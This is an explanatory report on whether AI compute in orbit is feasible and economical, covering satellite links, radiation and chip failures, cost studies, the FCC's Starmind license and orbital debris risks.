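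Synchronizing less often could help more. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets groups of chips train separately and combine their results only every few hundred steps. This greatly reduces traffic between the groups but can make training less efficient.

Van Berkel finds no network penalty for running inference in orbit if the model fits on one satellite. The speed of the memory inside the rack limits inference, and that speed is the same in orbit as on the ground.

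Some of the work in training a model also suits separate satellites. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Satellites could generate the attempts and send them to a data center on the ground, which would update the model. Sending a one-terabyte copy of the updated model to a satellite would take 80 seconds at 100 Gb/s.

### Google's Project Suncatcher

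Google wants to make training in orbit possible by flying satellites very close together. The power a receiver gets from a spreading laser beam falls with the square of the distance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that over 5,000 km, a 5-watt laser delivers at best 1.6 microwatts to a telescope 10 centimeters wide. A 9.6 Tb/s link, with 24 channels at different infrared wavelengths, needs about 240 microwatts. They estimate that satellites must be within about 300 km of each other to receive that much.

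Flying even closer allows several beams side by side. The longest distance at which a beam stays narrow enough is:

> distance = π × (beam radius)² ÷ wavelength

A beam 10 centimeters wide with a wavelength of 1.55 micrometers works up to about 5 km. A beam half as wide works up to 1.25 km, and four of them fit in the same telescope area. At 320 meters, sixteen beams fit, which would bring the link's capacity to about 150 Tb/s.

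In a laboratory test, Google sent 800 Gb/s in each direction through a short stretch of air, using off-the-shelf parts. This is a twelfth of the speed planned for a single beam. The test supports the choice of components, but it did not involve tracking a moving satellite.

The example cluster of 81 satellites has a radius of 1 km and flies at an altitude of about 650 km. Neighboring satellites are roughly 100–200 meters apart. Each satellite follows a slightly different orbit, but all the orbits take the same time. The cluster therefore stretches and contracts twice per orbit but returns to its original shape without using fuel.

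Earth's bulge at the equator gradually pulls the cluster apart. In Google's simulation, a small change to the cluster's shape reduces the necessary correction to less than 3 meters per second per year for each kilometer from the center, which takes little fuel. The control system has less room for error, because a satellite that drifts off course could hit a neighbor.

Google has not decided how large the satellites will be. With 120 kW of compute each, 81 of them would provide about 10 MW, too little for today's largest training runs. The number of satellites grows with the square of the cluster's radius, so a 1 GW cluster would need a radius of about 10 km. Satellites as large as AI1, which is 70 meters across, would also need wider spacing.

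### Radiation

Radiation in orbit gradually wears out transistors, and a single particle can flip a bit in memory or in a calculation. Chips designed to withstand radiation are several generations behind and too expensive, so an orbital data center has to use ordinary ones.

Google tested its Trillium chip, a tensor processing unit (TPU) for AI, in a proton beam. Behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, a chip in the planned orbit would absorb about 150 rad (a unit of radiation dose) a year, or 750 rad in five years. The first irregularities appeared in the memory at 2,000 rad, or about 13 years' worth in orbit. One chip received 15,000 rad, or 100 years' worth, without permanent damage.

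Radiation wear is therefore unlikely to be a serious problem for a five-year satellite in this orbit. Radiation is much stronger in higher orbits. Forethought estimates a dose of 1,000–2,000 rad a year at 800 km, even with the same shielding, and at that rate the memory would show its first irregularities within one to two years.

Temporary errors are more of a concern for training. The table converts Google's measurements into yearly rates and applies them to a gigawatt constellation of 8,000 satellites with 72 chips each. Other chips may have different error rates.

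| Type of error | Dose per error | Errors per chip per year | Time between errors in 576,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result without a warning | 17 rad | 8.8 | 6 seconds |
| Memory error that the chip detects but cannot correct | 44 rad | 3.4 | 16 seconds |
| Crash | 5,000 rad | 0.03 | 30 minutes |

For inference, the first row means about one wrong result per 3 million queries if each chip handles one query a second. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this rate is probably acceptable. In training, a wrong gradient can spread to every copy of the model, and an uncorrectable memory error can stop the whole run. A run that stopped every 16 seconds would make little progress, so the software would have to isolate faulty chips without stopping the others.

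Forethought does not expect uncorrectable memory errors to be a problem for training, but it assumes only 0.01–0.1 per chip per year. Google's measurements imply at least 34 times as many. The beam test may exaggerate the error rate, because it delivered a year's dose in nine seconds to 75 minutes. Two particles were therefore more likely to hit the same piece of data before the chip could correct the first error.

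The test also leaves out several things:

- **Heavier particles:** The beam contained only protons. Cosmic rays also include heavier nuclei, which can cause short circuits that destroy a chip.
- **Time:** A few hours in a beam cannot show how years of radiation, heat and vacuum combine.
- **Solar storms:** The average yearly dose hides short bursts with far more errors than usual.
- **Training:** Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that the effect on training needs further study.

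Shielding adds little mass. Forethought's figures imply that a 20-millimeter shell around $9 million of chips would weigh about 400 kilograms. At Forethought's hardware prices, that is roughly one kilogram per kilowatt.

### Chips that nobody can replace

When a chip in orbit fails, its share of the solar panels and radiators may go to waste. Forethought's failure rate of 9% a year leaves 62% of the chips working after five years. That rate comes from a Meta cluster of 16,384 H100s that had 419 failures in 54 days.

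Counting all 419 interruptions as chip failures would give a rate of 17% of the chips per year. The 9% counts only faults in the processors and their memory, which caused about half of the interruptions. The true rate in orbit could be lower, because some of these chips probably worked again after a restart and because satellites have no dust or humidity. Radiation and launch vibration could also make it higher.

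Spare chips delay the loss of capacity. Suppose a satellite carries 20% more chips than it needs, and the spares fail as often as the others. If 9% fail each year, the satellite falls below full capacity after 1.9 years and is down to 75% after five. To still have full capacity after five years, it would have to launch with 60% more chips than it needs, which also adds to the cost.

The alternative is to repair satellites with robots. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, works out what this would take for a 1 MW cluster with 200 replaceable computing units of 5 kilowatts each. He assumes 12% of the units fail each year. Without repairs, only 53% would still work after five years, so maintaining full capacity until then would require 89% more units as spares.

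| Yearly requirement | Per megawatt | For a terawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned replacements | 70 | 70 million |
| Planned replacements of outdated or worn parts | 323–349 | 323–349 million |
| Robot working time | 560–700 hours | 560–700 million hours |
| Supplies from Earth | 5.3–9.0 tonnes | 5.3–9.0 million tonnes |

Most of the work would be planned upgrades, not repairs. If each robot worked 3,500 hours a year, a terawatt would need at least 160,000 robots, and more to avoid delays when many parts fail at once. Even if the robots completed 99.99% of jobs without outside help, about 40,000 jobs a year would still require help. No one has operated anything close to this repair system in space, and Turyshev's failure rates are design assumptions, not measurements from orbit.

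Repairing satellites might not reduce the mass that rockets have to launch. At 18 kilograms per kilowatt, replacing a terawatt of satellites every five years would take 3.6 million tonnes a year, or about 4.5 million after allowing for broken chips. Turyshev's middle estimate for supplies is 6.6 million tonnes, but his cluster is much heavier, at 50–75 kilograms per kilowatt, and a lighter one would need fewer supplies. For satellites as light as SpaceX plans, replacing whole satellites looks simpler than repairing them and might require less launched mass.

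A disposable satellite still has to survive faults in its other parts. Turyshev calculates that a 5-kilowatt unit without coolant warms by about 0.4°C per second, which uses up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute. The satellite therefore has to cut the unit's power automatically within seconds.

### What has run in orbit

The 60-kilogram satellite that carried Starcloud's H100 ran Gemma, a small language model from Google. The company also used it to train nanoGPT, a tiny model popular for teaching. Both models fit on one chip, so the training didn't need the links between chips that make large models difficult to train.

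China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 language model, according to Forethought. This involved more satellites than Starcloud's test, but running a model is much easier to divide among satellites than training one.

Google launched its first Suncatcher prototype on October 1, 2026, ahead of its original target of early 2027. The satellite, which Google built with the Earth-imaging company Planet, carries four TPUs (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*) and is about the size of a fridge (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*).

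The satellite had returned its first AI response by the end of October (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). The mission tests how launch, radiation and extreme temperatures affect the chips. Training also depends on formation flying and fast links between neighboring satellites, which a single satellite cannot test.

Starcloud has ordered Starlink laser terminals for its next 25 satellites. The cloud company Crusoe planned to put its software on a Starcloud satellite in late 2026 and offer customers computing time from early 2027. Months of use by paying customers would provide better evidence than short demonstrations, because they would show how often the hardware fails.

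### Delay and data rates to the ground

A signal takes a few milliseconds to reach a satellite overhead, but satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit are never overhead at noon near the equator. A user there at noon could be about 11,000 km from the nearest satellite along the relay path, which adds about 75 milliseconds for the round trip. A chatbot user would hardly notice. An AI agent that consults websites on the ground 100 times, one after another, would lose about 7.5 seconds, which is minor in a task that takes many minutes.

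The amount of data depends on what the AI produces. At the 0.213 joules per token that Gaalema and colleagues estimate for Rubin, a megawatt generates about 4.7 million tokens per second. At four bytes per token, text output is only 0.15 Gb/s. Bargatin and colleagues allow 10 Gb/s per megawatt, which leaves room for images and other large files.

| | Text only | Bargatin and colleagues' estimate |
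|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 0.15 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s |
| 1 GW | 150 Gb/s | 10 Tb/s |
| 1 TW | 150 Tb/s | 10,000 Tb/s |
| Links of 200 Gb/s needed for 1 TW | 750 | 50,000 |

The 200 Gb/s in the last row is the record for a laser link from low orbit to the ground, which NASA's TBIRD mission set in 2023. Clouds block lasers, so an operator would need extra ground stations in places with different weather. Radio works through clouds but has less capacity. Sending down the output from a terawatt of text generation would be manageable, but video generation at that scale would require a huge new ground network.

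Sending data collected in space to Earth for processing takes time and bandwidth. *When to compute in space* (Thummala and Falco, 2025) proposes a method for choosing where to process it. The method first excludes every location that fails a fixed requirement for delay, reliability, quality, cost or legality, then scores the rest with a weighted average.

In one of their examples, software has to detect a cyberattack on a spacecraft within 250 milliseconds. With their illustrative numbers, the spacecraft's own computer takes 90 milliseconds and an orbital data center takes 180, but a data center on the ground takes 320 and a computer at the ground station takes 600, which is too slow. Starcloud already has a customer of this kind, Capella Space, and analyzes its radar images in orbit. Such work is a natural first market, but it would probably use only a tiny fraction of a terawatt.

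## Comparing the cost of compute in orbit and on Earth

The choice between orbit and Earth depends mostly on the levelized cost of compute, which is everything an operator pays over a system's life, including interest, divided by the useful computing the system delivers. A fair comparison uses the same chips in both places, counts only chips that still work, covers the same number of years and includes every cost.

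Buildings last much longer than satellites, so their prices have to be converted into yearly costs:

> yearly cost = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the interest rate and n is the lifetime in years. Nishball and colleagues assume 10.3% and 15 years for a building on Earth. For the first satellites they assume a lifetime of five years and a rate of 15%, because investors want a higher return on an immature technology. Each $1,000 spent then costs $134 a year for the building and $298 a year for the satellites.

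### Why free sunlight saves so little

Nishball and colleagues estimate these costs for a B300 processor installed in 2026:

| Cost per processor per hour | Earth | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $1.81 | $2.00 |
| Building, or satellite and launch | $0.36 | $6.29 |
| Operation, including electricity | $0.21 | $0.36 |
| **Total** | **$2.37** | **$8.64** |
| **With spare chips and downtime** | **$2.49** | **$10.91** |

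Electricity on Earth costs about $0.18 per processor-hour, less than 8% of the total. The processor and its share of the server draw 1.9 kilowatts at full power. They run at 80% of that and need another 35% for cooling and losses, and electricity costs 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Van Berkel puts the energy bill of a 1 GW data center at $0.6 billion a year, which is about 7% of the $8.5 billion annual total in Epoch AI's *AI Datacenter Cost Breakdown*.

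The higher interest rate in orbit adds $0.19 an hour to the cost of the servers, which cancels the saving on electricity. Even if satellites, launches and ground control were free and interest rates were equal, an orbital operator would save only the building and operating costs on Earth, which come to $0.57 an hour, or 24% of the total.

Some comparisons weigh the cost of launch against the cost of electricity on Earth but leave out the cost of the satellite. *The $200/kg Threshold* (Harper, 2026) discusses the launch price at which Google's analysis suggests orbital data centers start to make economic sense. At $200 per kilogram and 18 kilograms per kilowatt, launching a kilowatt costs $3,600, or $720 a year over five years. By van Berkel's figures, a kilowatt of computing on Earth uses about $600 of electricity a year. These costs are close, but the launch figure doesn't include buying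 the satellite.

### What the studies found

Forethought compares three ways of building on Earth with three orbital cases, and assumes $25.6 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt in all six. The consulting firm BCG compares total costs over 20 years. Turyshev calculated in April 2026 how much an operator could afford to pay for satellites and launches. *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, November 2026) reports on a later Turyshev paper that compares complete systems.

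| Study and orbital case | Orbit | Earth | Orbit ÷ Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, $250/kg launch | $48.2 billion per GW over 5 years | $36.8–42.5 billion | 1.1–1.3 |
| Forethought, $100/kg | $35.0 billion | $36.8–42.5 billion | 0.8–0.95 |
| Forethought, $50/kg | $30.3 billion | $36.8–42.5 billion | 0.7–0.8 |
| Nishball and colleagues, 2026 | $10.91 per processor-hour | $2.49 | 4.4 |
| BCG, today | $660–750 million per MW over 20 years | $230–300 million | 2.5–3 |
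| BCG, in 5–10 years | | | 1.5–1.8 |
| BCG, full Starship savings | | | 1.1–1.2 |
| Turyshev, April | Launch and satellite must cost under $250–1,000 per kg | $10,000–40,000 per kW, without chips | 1 at that limit |
| Turyshev, later paper, $100/kg | | | 1.2–1.3 |

Nishball and colleagues expect compute in orbit to cost about 30% more than compute on Earth in the early 2030s and about the same by around 2040. If construction on Earth stalls, they expect the costs to be nearly equal in the early 2030s. Forethought thinks orbit could become competitive within three to five years if Starship stays on track. BCG does not expect costs to be equal this decade.

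The studies roughly agree on the cost of compute on Earth. Converted to yearly costs, their estimates range from $7 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt. For orbit, they range from $6 billion per gigawatt in Forethought's cheapest future case to $50 billion in Nishball and colleagues' model with 2026 technology.

TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* reports a much higher estimate from Google's head of data center energy, who said that data centers in space could cost up to 100 times as much as on Earth. That would be around a trillion dollars a year per gigawatt. That estimate might be true of a small prototype, but none of these studies supports it for a large system.

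### Why the estimates differ

Launch prices explain only part of the disagreement. In Nishball and colleagues' model, launching a 30.5-kilowatt B300 cluster costs $1.6 million, about half of the $3.1 million cost of everything except the computers. If launches were free, their estimate for orbit would fall from $10.91 to about $6.80, still 2.7 times the cost on Earth.

The price of the satellite matters more. The other $1.5 million comes to about $49,000 per kilowatt. Forethought doesn't give a single price for the satellite, but its $100/kg case implies one:

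1. Radiators weigh 2.8 kilograms per kilowatt and make up 8% of the mass, so the whole satellite weighs 35 kilograms per kilowatt.
2. Everything except the chips costs $9,400 per kilowatt, including 38% extra to make up for failed chips. Without the extra, it costs $6,800.
3. Launching 35 kilograms costs $3,500, which leaves $3,300 for the satellite.

Excluding its computers, the satellite costs about $95 per kilogram of total mass in Forethought's case and roughly $1,500 in Nishball and colleagues'. A family car costs perhaps $20–30 per kilogram and an airliner over $1,000. The higher satellite estimate is for the first few built, and mass production should lower it a lot. Reaching the lower estimate would require making spacecraft nearly as cheaply as consumer goods, which no company has done.

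Radiators are part of this difference. In Forethought's $100/kg case, they make up about 2% of the total cost, or $0.7 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $3 billion for cooling on Earth. BCG assumes 4 m² of radiator per kilowatt, around three times as much as Forethought. Radiators as heavy as the Space Station's would raise Forethought's total from $35.0 billion to about $45 billion per gigawatt, even if they cost no more to build.

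A satellite's short life roughly doubles its yearly cost. A reader replying to Forethought points out that a data center on Earth can keep old chips running, replace them early or sell them, while a satellite has to leave orbit after about five years. Turyshev considers replacing the computers every four years on a spacecraft that lasts 10–15 years. According to Tomaswick, the later paper finds that this cuts the launched mass by 43% but the cost per calculation by only 10%, because new processors and memory are expensive.

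Including interest can make either orbit or Earth look cheaper, depending on the rates. Forethought appears to leave it out. At an equal rate of 10.3%, interest would add about 33% to the cost of a five-year satellite but 140% to the cost of equipment on Earth that lasts 20 years, so leaving it out makes Earth look cheaper relative to orbit. A higher rate in orbit would raise the cost of orbit relative to Earth. Paying 15% instead of 10.3% on the chips alone would add about $4 billion per gigawatt over five years.

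The studies also account for failed chips differently. Nishball and colleagues add 20% for spares and assume that the processors are available 95% of the time, which together raise the whole orbital cost by 26%. Forethought adds 38% to the cost of satellites and launches but nothing for chips, because it assumes that an operator on Earth would have to buy the same replacements. But Nishball and colleagues put the cost of servicing the servers on Earth at only 1.6% of the cluster's price. If that covers most replacements, only the orbital operator would have to buy extra chips. In that case, if 80% of the chips were working on average, Forethought's orbital estimate would rise from $35.0 billion to about $41 billion, 10% more than its cheapest option on Earth.

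BCG says that processors account for about half of the orbital cost, or $330–375 million per megawatt. That is more than its total for a data center on Earth, processors included, so BCG must assume that an orbital operator buys many more chips or pays more for them. Its results also depend heavily on the failure rate. In its forecast for the next 5–10 years, compute in orbit costs 1.8 times as much as on Earth with 30% failures and 1.5 times as much with 10%, but BCG does not state the period over which it counts failures.

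Turyshev gives a formula for the loss of whole satellites:

> cost multiplier = λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT))

If 10% of satellites fail each year over a planned life of five years, each unit of computing costs 27% more than it would with no failures. At 20% a year, it costs 58% more. Turyshev also calculates a cost multiplier of 1.93 for 10% failures combined with chips that lose 20% of their value a year as better ones appear. That multiplier would overstate the cost of orbit relative to Earth, because chips on the ground become outdated too. Only the losses from the delay before launch and the difficulty of upgrading chips are specific to orbit.

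The comparison also depends on how the data center on Earth is powered. At $100 per kilogram, Forethought's orbital data center is 18% cheaper than one on Earth powered by solar panels and batteries alone, but only 7% cheaper than one on the grid and 5% cheaper than one with solar panels and gas backup. In the later Turyshev paper, orbit and Earth cost the same only if electricity on Earth costs about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than industrial customers pay even in California.

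### Changing the launch price and the mass

Forethought's $100/kg case can be turned into a formula for the cost of one kilowatt over five years:

> orbital cost = $25,600 + 1.38 × (launch price × mass per kilowatt + satellite price)

The $25,600 is for computing hardware, and 1.38 is the allowance for failed chips. With launches at $100 per kilogram, 35 kilograms per kilowatt and a satellite price of $3,300:

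> $25,600 + 1.38 × ($3,500 + $3,300) ≈ $35,000, or $35.0 billion per gigawatt

The table keeps the satellite price at $3,300 and changes the other two numbers. Results are in billions of dollars per gigawatt.

| Launch price | 10 kg/kW (Musk) | 18 kg/kW (AI1) | 35 kg/kW (Forethought) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500/kg | 50.9 | 67.4 | 102.6 |
| $500/kg | 37.1 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| $250/kg | 33.6 | 36.4 | 42.2 |
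| $100/kg | 31.5 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| $50/kg | 30.8 | 31.4 | 32.6 |

Forethought's cheapest option on Earth costs $36.8 billion. Computing in orbit costs the same at a launch price of about $480 per kilogram for the lightest satellite, $270 for the middle one and $140 for the heaviest. Below $100 per kilogram, further cuts in the launch price make little difference, because chips then account for most of the cost.

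Changing the satellite price has a much larger effect. If the satellite costs more than about $8,100 per kilowatt, compute in orbit would cost more than on Earth even with free launches. Gaalema and colleagues estimate $16,000–48,000 per kilowatt for Starlink-type solar panels alone. With Nishball and colleagues' satellite price of $49,000 per kilowatt, the total would still be $93 billion per gigawatt if launches were free. A break-even launch price is therefore of little use unless the assumed satellite price is given with it.

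Turyshev's April paper combines the two prices in one condition:

> (launch price + satellite price per kg) × mass per kilowatt ≤ cost of infrastructure on Earth

If a satellite has a mass of 40 kilograms per kilowatt, and power, cooling and buildings on Earth cost $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt, an operator can spend $250–1,000 per kilogram on the satellite and its launch before orbit costs more than Earth. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links and operations lowers this limit by $25 per kilogram. Turyshev's benchmark for a dedicated Falcon 9 launch is about $3,400 per kilogram, excluding the satellite.

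This simple condition compares purchase prices without accounting for the longer life of buildings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts infrastructure on Earth at $14 billion per gigawatt, or $14,000 per kilowatt. At 10.3% interest, five years' use of infrastructure that lasts 15 years is worth about half its price, or $7,000 per kilowatt. Five years of electricity add about $2,300. The operator could then spend $9,300 per kilowatt on the satellite and its launch. That is about $230 per kilogram if the satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, or $520 if it weighs 18.

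### Testing Musk's forecast

By Musk's February 2026 forecast, space would become the cheapest place for AI compute between early 2028 and early 2029. None of the studies supports this as a central forecast. Forethought's estimate is the most optimistic, at three to five years from May 2026, or 2029–2031. Bain & Company's *Orbital Data Centers Beyond the Grid* expects orbital data centers to start scaling up in the early 2030s. Nishball and colleagues expect orbit only to come close to cost parity by then, even if construction on Earth stalls.

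Musk will be right only if, by early 2029, a satellite like AI1 costs about $270 per kilogram or less to launch and has a price near Forethought's $3,300 per kilowatt. Starship might bring launch costs that low if its upper stage can fly several times, which it has not yet done. Reaching the satellite price would require very cheap mass production within about two years of the first prototypes. Chips would also have to fail no more often than Forethought assumes, and investors would have to accept interest rates close to those for projects on Earth. All of this is possible, but it is very unlikely to happen in time.

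Parity around 2040 is also uncertain. Nishball and colleagues assume that satellites launched from 2032 last ten years, that interest rates for orbital projects fall to the level on Earth within about a decade, and that ground control becomes much cheaper. Together these changes would lower today's cost of $10.91 only to about $7, so most of the remaining improvement has to come from cheaper satellites and launches.

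### Cheaper panels and batteries on Earth

Companies building on Earth can also benefit from progress in solar power. Forethought estimates that solar power in orbit costs about the same as off-grid power on Earth at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram. At that price, a kilowatt costs $5,588 from Starlink-type panels in orbit and $5,590 from solar panels, batteries and gas backup on Earth.

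The break-even launch price falls to about $75 per kilogram if the cost of the equipment on Earth is spread over 20 years instead of five, with 10.3% interest for both orbit and Earth. Replacing worn-out batteries would raise that price somewhat.

Halving the price of solar panels saves about $600 per kilowatt in orbit and $670 on Earth over five years, so it hardly changes the comparison. Cheaper batteries favor Earth, since satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit need very few. If panels and batteries both halved in price, the break-even launch price would drop from $75 to about $50.

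Forethought replies that orbit would keep an advantage even if batteries fell to $50 per kilowatt-hour, less than a third of the price it assumes today. Orbit would then still be cheaper than using only solar panels and batteries on Earth at launch prices up to $519 per kilogram. But that limit falls to about $200 if the system on Earth lasts 20 years and both systems are financed at the same interest rate, and a builder who can get gas turbines has a cheaper option anyway. Lighter panels would help orbit more than any of these price changes. Forethought's lighter design would raise the $75 break-even launch price to $210 per kilogram.

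### Paying more for orbit

A company might accept a higher cost to get its chips running sooner. Nishball and colleagues estimate that starting up 200 MW six months early is worth $400–500 million, which scales to $4–5 billion for a gigawatt that starts a year early. At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, Forethought's orbital data center costs $11.4 billion more than the cheapest one on Earth. It would have to start two to three years earlier to make up that difference.

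With today's technology, orbital compute would lose money however long the delay on Earth, because it would cost about $50 billion a year per gigawatt and bring in $12–13 billion. In the early 2030s, it is expected to cost 30% more than compute on Earth. At the present cost on Earth of $11.5 billion, that would be about $15 billion, still more than the revenue. Orbit would then be profitable only if a shortage of data centers on Earth pushed up the price of compute, and for the next few years chips are likely to be scarcer than places to put them.

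Permitting could cause such a shortage. Forethought argues that a satellite operator deals with a few federal agencies and can then launch continuously, while every site on Earth needs its own approvals.

SpaceX has the strongest reason to build in orbit before it is cheaper than building on Earth, because it can launch at cost instead of paying the market price. Forethought suggests that SpaceX could accept early losses to secure the market while it has no rival with a fully reusable rocket. BCG also expects companies that both build and launch their own satellites to have a lasting advantage. But if outside customers would pay $1,000 per kilogram for a flight, SpaceX gives up that revenue when it launches its own satellites instead, so its advantage is greatest when its rockets would otherwise stand idle.

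Some customers might pay more for compute in orbit because of security. Forethought thinks that orbit would make it harder to steal an AI model, since no employee or intruder can reach the hardware, though ground stations and the factory remain weak points. But satellites are easier to destroy than buildings. According to the reply to Forethought, armed forces that need computing close to their sensors may care less about price.

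BCG expects orbital data centers to win 10–15% of the AI data center market by 2040, worth $240–320 billion a year. The largest category in its forecast is AI work that can wait, such as generating videos or translating documents in bulk. This part of the forecast is weak, because customers who can tolerate a delay could use orbit but have no reason to pay more for it. BCG's other categories are stronger but smaller. Governments may want to keep sensitive data off foreign networks, although many could do that with a data center at home. Satellite operators can save bandwidth by processing their images in orbit.

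## Checking orbital crowding, atmospheric effects and regulation

Even if computing became cheaper in orbit than on Earth, a terawatt of it would still need enough room in orbit and permission to use that room. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US satellites, gave SpaceX part of that permission on November 25, 2026, when it authorized up to one million satellites for Starmind.

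### The Starmind license

SpaceX applied in January, calling the project a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all the energy of its star, according to an FCC (2026) notice. The application covered altitudes of 500–2,000 km. According to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026), the license covers only 500–1,002 km.

The order is only 14 pages long, according to *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026). It sets four deadlines. The last column below assumes 175 kilowatts per satellite, within the 160–210 kilowatts reported for the October version of AI1.

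| Deadline | Working satellites | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | 175 kW |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 17.5 GW |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 87.5 GW |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 175 GW |

To meet a deadline, satellites must be working in their assigned orbits, not just launched, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). The second deadline is already demanding, given that SpaceX has just over 11,000 satellites in orbit today, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

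Until 2033, however, the license costs SpaceX almost nothing to keep. Canales (2026) notes in *Starmind: licensed, not proven* that the FCC did not ask for a bond, a sum that an operator forfeits if it fails to build. Canales used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the license. The missing bond matters less than the late deadline, since earlier FCC rules capped such bonds at $5 million.

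The license lasts 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. If SpaceX certifies the satellite in 2028, the license will expire in 2043, only three years after the deadline for the full constellation.

Two SpaceX competitors, Viasat and Amazon's satellite subsidiary Kuiper, asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX's application, as did the American Astronomical Society (AAS). SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) defended the project as a way to meet surging demand for AI computing. ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) reports that the FCC concluded the satellites serve the public interest and dismissed environmental objections as outside its authority.

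### The undecided part above 600 km

SpaceX cannot yet use most of the orbits it wants. The license covers six altitude bands, but the FCC accepted the plan for avoiding debris only for the two below 600 km. The other four start at 686 km or higher. GeekRadar explains that SpaceX must submit a final debris plan and have its license modified before it puts satellites in these higher bands. Canales finds that SpaceX's layout places nearly all of the satellites in them.

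The FCC normally requires satellites in low orbit to reenter the atmosphere within five years of the end of their missions. SpaceX asked for the option of moving some of its higher satellites to disposal orbits around Earth or the Sun instead, and the FCC deferred that request.

The agency has treated this altitude as a dividing line before. In January 2026, it approved 7,500 more Starlink satellites but put off a decision on another 14,988 meant for orbits above 600 km, according to SatNews (2026).

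Air drag brings debris down faster from lower orbits. NASA's debris office estimates that debris below 600 km usually falls back within several years. At 800 km it can take centuries, and above 1,000 km a thousand years or more. A computing satellite that fails intact would come down sooner than these figures suggest because its panels are huge for its weight, but dense fragments from a collision would not.

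### How many satellites a terawatt needs

A terawatt would take about 5.7 million satellites of 175 kilowatts each, and the license covers less than a fifth of that number. The license also covers too few satellites for SpaceX's goal of adding 100 GW a year, which would eventually put 500 GW, or 2.9 million satellites, in orbit.

Using one-megawatt satellites would cut the number needed for a terawatt to a million, but each would need around 5,700 m² of solar panels. The total area that debris could hit would stay about the same. Operators would have fewer objects to steer, but each collision would destroy more hardware.

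### Why dawn-dusk orbits are scarce

An ordinary low orbit can have any tilt and face any direction. A sun-synchronous orbit can have only one tilt at each altitude, and the dawn-dusk requirement also fixes the direction it faces, so each altitude has just one ideal path.

The number of satellites that fit depends on the gaps between them. A lane in the middle of the licensed range is about 44,700 km long, and the range is 502 km deep. The gaps in this table are illustrative:

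| Gap within a lane | Gap between lanes | Satellites | Compute at 175 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 10 km | 22,000 | 4 GW |
| 20 km | 10 km | 112,000 | 20 GW |
| 20 km | 1 km | 1.1 million | 197 GW |
| 5 km | 1 km | 4.5 million | 790 GW |
| 20 km between clusters of 81 | 10 km | 9.1 million | 1.6 TW |

Starlink's first groups of satellites were 10 km apart in altitude. Satellites in the same orbit move at about 7.5 km per second, so each covers a 20 km gap in less than three seconds. This spacing is safe as long as they all move at the same speed, but it leaves little time if one drifts.

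The last row uses clusters like those in Google's Project Suncatcher and shows how Google could arrive at "terawatts of compute capacity" in this band. However, Google's example puts neighboring satellites 100–200 meters apart, which is very tight for satellites 70 meters across.

Operators could also make room by using orbits slightly off the dawn-dusk line, but the paths would then cross near the poles. Satellites whose orbits are 15° apart would pass each other there at a relative speed of about 2 km per second. Earth-observation satellites in other sun-synchronous orbits pass through the same regions, often at much steeper angles. The dawn-dusk line also has existing users, and Boucher reports that the first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones.

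### From thousands to tens of billions

Published estimates of how many satellites low orbit can hold differ widely because they measure different things. Musk told the Financial Times in 2021 that there was room for tens of billions. He treated each altitude as a surface larger than Earth's, with another surface every 10 meters or so. His estimate includes the space that satellites occupy but hardly any of the space they need to avoid each other.

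At the other extreme, the debris researchers Hugh Lewis and Donald Kessler calculated in 2025 that most altitudes between 520 and 1,000 km already hold so many objects that collisions create fragments faster than drag removes them. By that standard, almost the whole altitude range in the Starmind license is over the limit even without Starmind's satellites.

Neither number is a good limit for a terawatt. Musk's doesn't account for failures, and the Lewis and Kessler result describes a process that takes decades or centuries and that operators can counteract by removing dead satellites. Estimates of the second kind depend mainly on the share of satellites that fail, how well the others avoid collisions, and the density of the upper atmosphere. That density is falling because carbon dioxide cools and shrinks the upper atmosphere, which reduces drag. Researchers at MIT estimated in 2025 that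 this could cut the capacity below 1,000 km by 50–66% by 2100 if emissions stay high.

### How collisions could cascade

In 2009, a working Iridium communications satellite and a dead Russian one collided at an altitude of about 790 km and produced around 2,000 pieces large enough to track. Each piece can destroy another satellite, which produces more pieces. Kessler described this chain reaction, now called the Kessler syndrome, in 1978.

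A rough formula from the physics of gases gives the number of collisions among satellites that can no longer steer:

> collisions per year = ½ × N² × A × v × t ÷ V

The expected number of collisions between dead satellites each year is about N²Avt/(2V), where N is the number of dead satellites, A is the area within which two of them would touch, v is their relative speed, t is the number of seconds in a year and V is the volume of space they move through. Suppose 1% of a million satellites are dead, spread evenly between altitudes of 500 and 1,002 km and moving in random directions. If each has 1,000 m² of panels, A is about 0.002 km². At a relative speed of 10 km per second in a volume of 320 billion km³, there would be about 100 collisions a year.

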